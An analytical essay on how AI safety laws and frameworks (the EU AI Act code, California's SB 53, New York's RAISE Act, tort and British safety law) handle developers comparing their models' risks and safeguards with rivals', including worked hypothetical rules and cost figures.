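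Follower may find it hard to use Leader's model as its reference. A provider needs "sufficient visibility" into characteristics of the reference model such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues assume that a provider has this visibility into its own models, and into any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. They don't specify how much less information would be enough, so Follower would probably need Leader to share some confidential material. Publisher's weights are public, but Follower may lack other information about the model. An open-weight model that can guide a beginner through a hospital break-in is also a poor candidate for a safe reference.

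The provision mainly helps a company release successive versions of its own model. Once a qualifying model has had its own full assessment, it can become the reference for the next one, so small increases could still add up. The margin for uncertainty makes this less likely, but the code has no explicit rule that ties each new model to the first reference. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

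On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of which covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, though the Commission hasn't named them.

### Can a provider relax refusals on the same ground?

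Williams and colleagues conclude that, under the code, providers may apparently compare themselves with open models when deciding on security, but that it is less clear whether they may do so for safety mitigations such as refusals and filters. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, helped to draft the code, so the uncertainty is probably not just the result of a careless reading.

Commitment 6, on security, expressly exempts models weaker than a downloadable model, but Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, has no such exemption. Commitment 5 requires mitigations that are "appropriate" and keep the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable. A lawyer could argue that the drafters deliberately left an exemption out of Commitment 5, since they wrote one into Commitment 6.

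A lawyer for Follower could reply that its model poses little risk if attackers can get the same help from Publisher. Providers write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and they may study the capabilities of other models on the market when they assess a risk. The code also calls for mitigation in proportion to the risk.

The first argument seems stronger. A thief who steals an inferior model gains little that he couldn't download, whereas weaker refusals also affect attackers who wouldn't switch to another model and users who never meant any harm. Follower could reasonably use Publisher's model as evidence of how much a particular filter achieves, but it would still have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Until the AI Office or a court decides the point, a provider takes a legal risk if it relaxes its refusals because a better model can be downloaded.

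Other companies' conduct can also make Follower's duties stricter. Samwald and colleagues expect that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless less advanced ones can conclusively rule out the risk. They define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology. If Leader develops a much better filter, Follower may have to adopt it or something as good. Under the code, then, other companies' conduct can loosen or tighten a follower's duties, but the best safeguards carry more weight than the worst.

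### Computing and revenue thresholds in American states

Neither California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025) nor New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) compares a developer's models with the most advanced ones.

| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold | Can a better rival model take a company's model out of the law's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ FLOP, which a provider can contest | None | Yes, if the Commission accepts that the model is no longer among the most advanced |
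| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year for the fullest duties | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | No |

Under SB 53, a company above both the computing and revenue thresholds must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what safeguards it uses. A company above only the computing threshold has lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting critical safety incidents. A start-up with the most advanced model and $100 million in revenue therefore has lighter duties than a giant that trails it, because duties under these laws depend on a company's size rather than its rank.

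SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A model that repeats instructions from a library book therefore doesn't create a catastrophic risk under the law, but one that gives instructions otherwise available only from Publisher's model can. Because California uses this pre-AI baseline, a follower can't rely on the exclusion just because another company's chatbot already gives the same information.

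SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, so it doesn't set how strong Follower's safeguards must be. It also doesn't forbid a clause that relaxes them when a rival is careless. If Follower's framework included such a clause, a rival's release could change what Follower has to do, but Follower would still have to stay within the terms it had published. If it materially changed the framework instead, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

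SB 53 also covers only some of the harm in the hospital case. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a model only guides a human through one hospital's network may fall outside the definition.

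### If a hospital sues

Whatever these statutes require, a hospital could sue Follower for negligence after a break-in. The hospital would normally have to prove that Follower owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm.

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's failure. Suppose Follower negligently left out a filter that would have stopped an attacker from using its model in a break-in. Follower's failure caused the break-in if the attacker would otherwise have given up. But if he would have succeeded with Publisher's model an hour later, Follower can argue that its failure wasn't the cause, which is the legal form of the excuse that somebody else would have supplied the help.

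Courts make exceptions to the "but for" test when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it destroyed the plaintiff's property. Under a strict version of that test, the railway could have escaped liability by showing that the other fire would have done the same damage. The court instead allowed liability if the railway's fire was a substantial factor in causing the damage.

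Williams and colleagues use asbestos to show how this reasoning might apply to AI companies. A worker spends his career at five mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Protection at one mine would still have left him with four exposures, so each company can say that its own failure made no difference. At least four mines would have had to protect him to prevent the cancer. In some jurisdictions, courts would nevertheless hold each company liable. Williams and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not attempt a full legal analysis.

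English courts relaxed the rule in asbestos cases for a different reason. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers couldn't prove which employer's asbestos had caused their cancer, and the House of Lords let them recover damages from employers that had materially increased the risk. That decision helps when nobody can tell which source did the damage. The difficulty in the five-mine example is that there was more than enough exposure to cause the harm, even if everyone knows exactly what happened.

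The analogy with AI is closest when several models contribute to the same injury. Williams and colleagues mention fake sexual images of a real person. If five models each produce images of one woman and all the images circulate, each developer has contributed to her injury, even if four sets of images would have been almost as bad.

All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, but in a typical hospital break-in the attacker may have used only Follower's model, with Publisher's available as a backup. A court might refuse to excuse Follower on the basis of a second attack that never took place, or it might reduce the damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge in New Hampshire grabbed a badly protected electric wire and was electrocuted. The court held that the damages should reflect what would have happened to him if he had kept falling. But the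 boy had already begun to fall, whereas Follower would have to prove that the attacker would have found another model, switched to it and succeeded.

Conversely, if the attacker used only Publisher's model, Follower did not cause the break-in, however weak its safeguards were. If he needed Publisher's model to steal a password and Follower's to take over the network, lacking either one would have stopped him, so each model passes the ordinary "but for" test and no exception is needed.

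Another obstacle is that a developer supplies a tool that a criminal chooses to misuse, whereas mine owners expose workers to danger directly. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime, though they may do so if the risk of that crime is what made the first party's conduct careless. The hospital would also have to prove which model the attacker used. A closed developer may have records of the conversation, but a downloaded model can run on the attacker's computer and leave the developer with no records. An open-weight follower could therefore create more risk and still be harder to sue.

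Even a successful claim may come too late, while a safety regulator can act before anybody is hurt. If Follower has $20 million and the break-in does $500 million of damage, Follower can't pay for most of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to take care than it would give a richer company.

### Each company's own undertaking

An employer can break British safety law by exposing the public to a risk, even if nobody is harmed. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to conduct their business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, people outside their workforce are not "exposed to risks". In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum had exposed the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling system. The prosecution didn't have to show that anyone had caught the disease or even inhaled the bacteria.

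Parliament wrote the Act mainly for workplaces, and it would be hard to apply to misuse of an AI model. But it illustrates how a duty can apply to each company separately. Leader, Follower and Publisher would each have to control the risks of their own business, and none could meet its duty by showing that another had neglected the same one.

*R v Associated Octel* (1996) shows how far that responsibility can extend. Octel hired a specialist contractor to repair a tank at its chemical plant, and one of the contractor's workers was badly burned in a flash fire. The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction because the repair was part of Octel's own undertaking, even though a contractor carried it out. By analogy, Follower might remain responsible for how it releases a model even if a hosting company runs the model for customers.

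What is reasonably practicable still depends partly on other people's conduct. In *Austin Rover Group v HM Inspector of Factories* (1990), a fire at a car plant killed a contractor's employee after contractors had ignored safety instructions. The House of Lords held that a company need not guard against misuse that it could not reasonably foresee. That would rarely help Follower, because it can hardly call misuse unforeseeable if testing has shown that its model can guide beginners through break-ins.

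Whether Publisher's model would help Follower is much less certain. The classic statement of the test, from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. In an ordinary workplace, the danger from the firm's own activity is the same as the harm a precaution would prevent overall, because putting a guard on one factory's saw doesn't cause injuries at another. With AI, the two can differ, because people blocked by one model can turn to another. In the original hospital case, Follower's own activity creates a risk of five break-ins a year, but a perfect filter would prevent only one.

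Section 3 concerns risks from the company's own undertaking, which favours counting all five. Weighing cost against benefit favours counting only one. Section 40 of the Act makes the defendant show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, so Follower would have to prove the lower figure if a court were to use it. A guess about where attackers would go next should not be enough proof.

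## Four rules tested on the same cases

The policies and laws on offer mix fixed thresholds with comparisons between models, so it is hard to tell how much work each part does. Four simpler rules keep the parts separate:

1. **Fixed level.** Every model above a set capability level for a danger needs the same safeguards against that danger.
2. **Available anywhere.** A developer may use lighter safeguards whenever another developer's model already offers the same capability, guarded or not.
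3. **Proven source.** A developer may use lighter safeguards against misuse only if it proves that attackers can get an equally capable model without effective safeguards. It may never go below a set minimum, and its other safeguards stay at full strength.
4. **Forecast.** A developer must start building the safeguards for whatever capability it is expected to reach within its preparation time, which is how long those safeguards take to build. They must work by the time it gets there.

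The wording of these rules and the results below are original analysis, but each rule resembles existing practice. In a report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage system that its members typically use. A model that crosses a capability threshold needs safeguards, and the developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, partly by considering the wider risk landscape. The first stage resembles the fixed-level rule, but the second can make the policy work like one of the relative rules. The Forum adds that some organisations use risk forecasts to plan when their safeguards must be ready. OpenAI's rival clause is the closest existing practice to the proven-source rule, but the clause's lower limit depends on the rival's safeguards.

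### The cases and the results

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a capability of 6, for hospital break-ins or biological weapons, and needs no safeguards against that misuse below 6. Full safeguards remove 90% of the help the model would give attackers, and lighter ones remove 50%.

- **Unguarded match.** Follower's closed model has a capability of 8 for break-ins, and so does Publisher's open-weight model, which has no working safeguards.
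- **Guarded match.** Follower's closed model has a capability of 8 for break-ins. The only other model that good is Leader's, which has full safeguards.
- **Level in biology.** Follower's model is far behind Leader's on general tests and scores only 5 for break-ins, but both models score 8 for biological weapons. Leader's has full safeguards.
- **Many users.** Follower's model scores 5 for break-ins and Leader's scores 8. But 50 million people ask Follower's chatbot for medical advice, compared with 5 million for Leader's.

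| Case | Fixed level | Available anywhere | Proven source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded match | Full | Lighter | Lighter against misuse, full against accidents and loss of control | Full, and ready on arrival |
| Guarded match | Full | Lighter | Full | Full, and ready on arrival |
| Level in biology | Full for biology | Lighter for biology | Full for biology | Full for biology, and ready on arrival |
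| Many users | Full for medical advice | Lighter for medical advice | Full for medical advice | Full for medical advice, with work on break-in safeguards under way |

### Where the rules disagree

The available-anywhere rule does the most harm in the guarded match, where lighter safeguards would let attackers get 4 from Follower's model instead of 0.8 from Leader's. A legislature could fix this by basing the rule on what attackers can actually get, but the rule would then include most of the proven-source rule.

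*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most developers' frameworks use this kind of comparison, measuring a new model against the current state of the art, such as open-weight models or existing closed ones.

In the unguarded match, the fixed-level and proven-source rules lead to different conclusions about whether full safeguards are worth their cost. Suppose, as before, that 100 people try to use Follower's model for break-ins and 30 would give up if stopped. Full safeguards stop 90% of attempts and cost $10 million a year, while lighter ones stop half and cost $1 million.

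| | Attempts prevented by lighter safeguards | Extra attempts prevented by full safeguards | Cost of each extra one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's model is available | 15 | 12 | $750,000 |
| No unguarded model is available | 50 | 40 | $225,000 |

Even with Publisher's model available, the first 15 break-ins cost less than $70,000 each to prevent, which is a good reason for the proven-source rule to have a minimum. The other 12 are harder to judge. Paying $750,000 to prevent a break-in may be worthwhile if the attack would have closed an emergency department, but not if hospitals could prevent more attacks by spending the same money on repairs.

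The minimum should consist of measures that are cheap or that stop people who wouldn't switch to another model. Follower could keep its refusal training and continue closing known attackers' accounts, but drop the expensive program that screens every conversation. It would have to keep monitoring the model for unauthorised actions, because that protects against loss of control. Koessler and colleagues give some support for treating misuse and loss of control differently. They prefer thresholds based on added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one, such as a rogue AI system.

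The biology case shows why a rule should set a separate level for each danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading companies, defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. Followers have recently trailed by three to eight months on most measures, so this definition would include most of them. But it would exclude a model 14 months behind overall, even if that model matched the leader in biology. The proposal acknowledges that some systems may be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

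Tse and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting their framework to open-weight models that approach the frontier in "risk-relevant domains". But they relax the safety work for releases well below the frontier without specifying whether they mean the frontier overall or in each domain. That choice would decide whether Follower's biology skills get the standard evaluations for a model level with the frontier or only the simplified ones.

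*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a release policy from the open-weight developer Thinking Machines, describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If this research succeeds, a company could have the best model overall but no dangerous biology capabilities to guard against. A rule based on overall rank would require too much of that company and too little of Follower.

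In the last case, the danger comes mainly from the number of users. Without safeguards, Follower's chatbot would seriously injure 500 people a year, at the earlier rate of one for every 100,000 users. Lighter safeguards would reduce that to 250, and full ones to 50. The available-anywhere rule would therefore allow 200 more injuries a year than the other rules, because it relies on the irrelevant fact that Leader's chatbot can also give medical advice.

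The other rules only partly solve the problem. With the same full safeguards, Leader's chatbot would harm only five people, because it has a tenth as many users as Follower's. None of the rules depends on the number of users, so none requires more of Follower than of Leader, even though an improvement to Follower's chatbot would prevent ten times as many injuries as the same improvement to Leader's. A regulator could require more as the number of users grows, much as the European Commission considers reach when it designates models.

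A fixed-level rule might not cover medical advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers' frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. If the rule set levels only for those dangers, Follower would owe no safeguards for its 50 million users until its model became much more capable in one of those areas.

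Only the forecast rule requires Follower to do anything about break-ins in this case. If its model gains 0.25 points a month, the model will reach the dangerous level in four months, so Follower should have started five months ago on any safeguards that take nine months to build. Even at half that rate, Follower should have started a month ago.

### Who has to prove what

The allocation of proof below is again original analysis, except where a source is named.

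| Rule | Who has to prove what | What evaluators measure | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | A developer that wants to go without the safeguards shows that its model is below the level | The model's own capability for each danger | When the model changes |
| Available anywhere | The developer names another model with the same capability | Both models' capabilities | When any developer releases or withdraws a model |
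| Proven source | The developer shows that attackers can get an equally capable, unguarded model | Both models, as attackers would use them | Every three months, and when either model or its safeguards change |
| Forecast | A developer that wants to start later shows that it will arrive later than its recent progress suggests | Its progress, planned training runs and the time each safeguard takes | Every three months, and before a large training run |

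The fixed-level rule is the easiest to administer because evaluators need to test only one model. Raman and colleagues describe a method that saves effort, in which evaluators start with a standard set of questions and bring in experts for intensive testing only if the score is high. Relying on the questions alone would be risky. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, notes that xAI and Magic put more emphasis on numerical benchmarks than most others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that companies may game thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden, and a fixed test score would be tempting to game.

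Somebody also has to choose the level and justify it. A regulator should review it from time to time as hospitals' defences change, basing the review on evidence about harm, not on how far the frontier has moved.

The available-anywhere rule requires very little proof. Follower can cite Leader's published test results without finding out how well Leader's safeguards work. In effect, a critic has to show that the comparison is misleading, and even if one did, a regulator couldn't act on it under this rule.

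Under the proven-source rule, Follower has to prove that Publisher's model is equally capable and that it is unguarded. If the evidence is unclear, the full safeguards stay. Evaluators could again check the upper end of the uncertainty range against the limit, and Raman and colleagues add that a range overlapping the limit should lead to a larger study. Suppose the regulator accepts a difference of up to 0.5 points, and a trial finds that Follower's model gives attackers 0.1 points more help than Publisher's, with a range from 0.5 less to 0.7 more. Follower fails because the upper end exceeds the limit, even though the average is within it. With four times as many participants, the range would narrow to roughly 0.2 less to 0.4 more, and Follower would pass.

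The trial also has to use the right attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* points out that company thresholds often don't specify whether they concern a novice or an expert. This omission matters even more when evaluators compare two models. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced team could extract from it through further training. That is cautious when deciding whether to release that model, but incautious when using it as the baseline for another. If a professional team could raise Publisher's model to 8 but a beginner gets only 5 from it, using 8 would make Follower's safeguards against beginners look redundant when they aren't. A comparison should use the version that the attackers in question can get, which may be one that a skilled team has already modified and posted.

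A second opinion would prevent many mistakes. In the earlier example of a company that checked a hundred rival models, half of its flags were mistakes. If an equally accurate and independent evaluator also had to agree, only about a tenth of the flags would be mistakes. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer. Evaluators will often know too little about a rival's safeguards to do that. Even OpenAI's routine review of other companies' models relies on "any public evidence" of their safeguards, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

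### A baseline that developers share

If each developer picks its own comparison model, the proven-source rule could still let Leader and Follower justify weaker safeguards by citing each other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that comparisons with competitors, without a shared baseline, can hide growing risk and create a false sense of safety. It doesn't propose a solution, but assigns the problem to developers, standards bodies, outside evaluators and intergovernmental bodies.

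A public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could keep a single list of unguarded models, recording how much help each can give with each danger and when it became available. Follower could cite only models on the list, so a rumour about Leader's safeguards would not be enough. The list would also show how much worse things had become, even if every release had passed its own comparison. For example, the most help available for break-ins might rise from 0.7 in 2023 to 5 this year and 8 the next.

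The drawback is that the list would help attackers choose a model, and some of them now fail because they don't know which one to use. The public body could keep the list confidential and tell a developer only whether its comparison passes. It could still publish the yearly totals.

### How often to look again

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers' frameworks differ in how often they require evaluations and in how much room they leave before a threshold. Less frequent evaluations require more room. If Follower's model gains 0.25 points a month and evaluators test it every three months, it can gain 0.75 points between tests. A regulator that wants safeguards in place by the time the model scores 6 should act on any result above 5.25. With yearly tests, the regulator would have to act on any result above 3, which would burden many harmless models.

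Three months is at the short end of recent capability lags, so a follower will usually have been tested at least once before it matches a leader. But testing on a fixed schedule isn't enough. Goemans (2026) argues that regulating models becomes less effective as more progress comes from improvements outside the base model. For example, Follower's and Publisher's models could both score 8 in June, and then Follower could give its model better tools for long tasks in July. If that raised its score to 9, Follower's model would be more useful to attackers than Publisher's, though its weights hadn't changed. Tse and colleagues would have developers retest after any material change in training, architecture, tool use, agent capabilities or how they release the model.

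### When the comparison model changes

The fixed-level rule requires nothing new of Follower when another company withdraws or repairs its model. The forecast rule is nearly as stable. Follower might be expected to arrive later if it was building on a model that is no longer available, but its duty would still depend on its own progress.

The available-anywhere rule has odd results. If Leader fixed every weakness in its safeguards, Follower could keep its own lighter ones, because the capability would still be on sale. But if Leader withdrew its model and no other developer offered the capability, Follower would suddenly owe full safeguards and might have none ready.

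Under the proven-source rule, Follower loses its permission in either event. Suppose the unguarded source was a closed model with a serious jailbreak, which its developer fixes in three weeks. If Follower has dismantled its classifiers and needs three months to rebuild them, its model will be the easiest source of help during those months. If it kept them trained but switched off, it could restore them within days. The rule should therefore let a developer cite a closed model only if it can restore its own safeguards about as fast as the other company can repair its model. That would make the permission less valuable, since Follower would no longer pay to run the safeguards but would still pay to maintain them.

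An open-weight comparison model is more durable because copies will remain even if Publisher takes down its download page. But hosting companies may also drop the model, and a beginner who could use it through a website may be unable to run it himself. Follower would then have to show again that its likely attackers can still get the same help.

### If Follower wants to publish

The rules become harder to apply if Follower wants to publish its weights. In the unguarded match, the available-anywhere rule would allow it. The proven-source rule would forbid it if the rule's minimum included closing known attackers' accounts, since people who download a model don't need accounts.

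Raman and colleagues would not let an open-weight release depend on any comparison with earlier ones, partly because nobody can recall published weights. Suppose Follower's model scored 8 in testing but can really give attackers 9. Follower can correct the mistake if it has only sold access to the model, but if it has published the weights, attackers keep the extra point permanently.

Tse and colleagues are more willing to rely on such comparisons, but stress that openness has benefits a risk comparison leaves out. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere, and local developers could adapt one to a language large companies neglect.

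A complete ban on the comparison seems too strict when the new model is clearly worse than an existing open-weight one at every step of an attack. If Publisher's model scores 8 and Follower's scores 6, publishing Follower's would give attackers nothing better than they already have, even if its true score were a point higher. The same error would permanently give attackers a more capable model if both had scored 8. A regulator could therefore accept Publisher's model as a reason to publish Follower's only when Follower's scores lower by more than the largest plausible error, after testers have tried to improve it by retraining.
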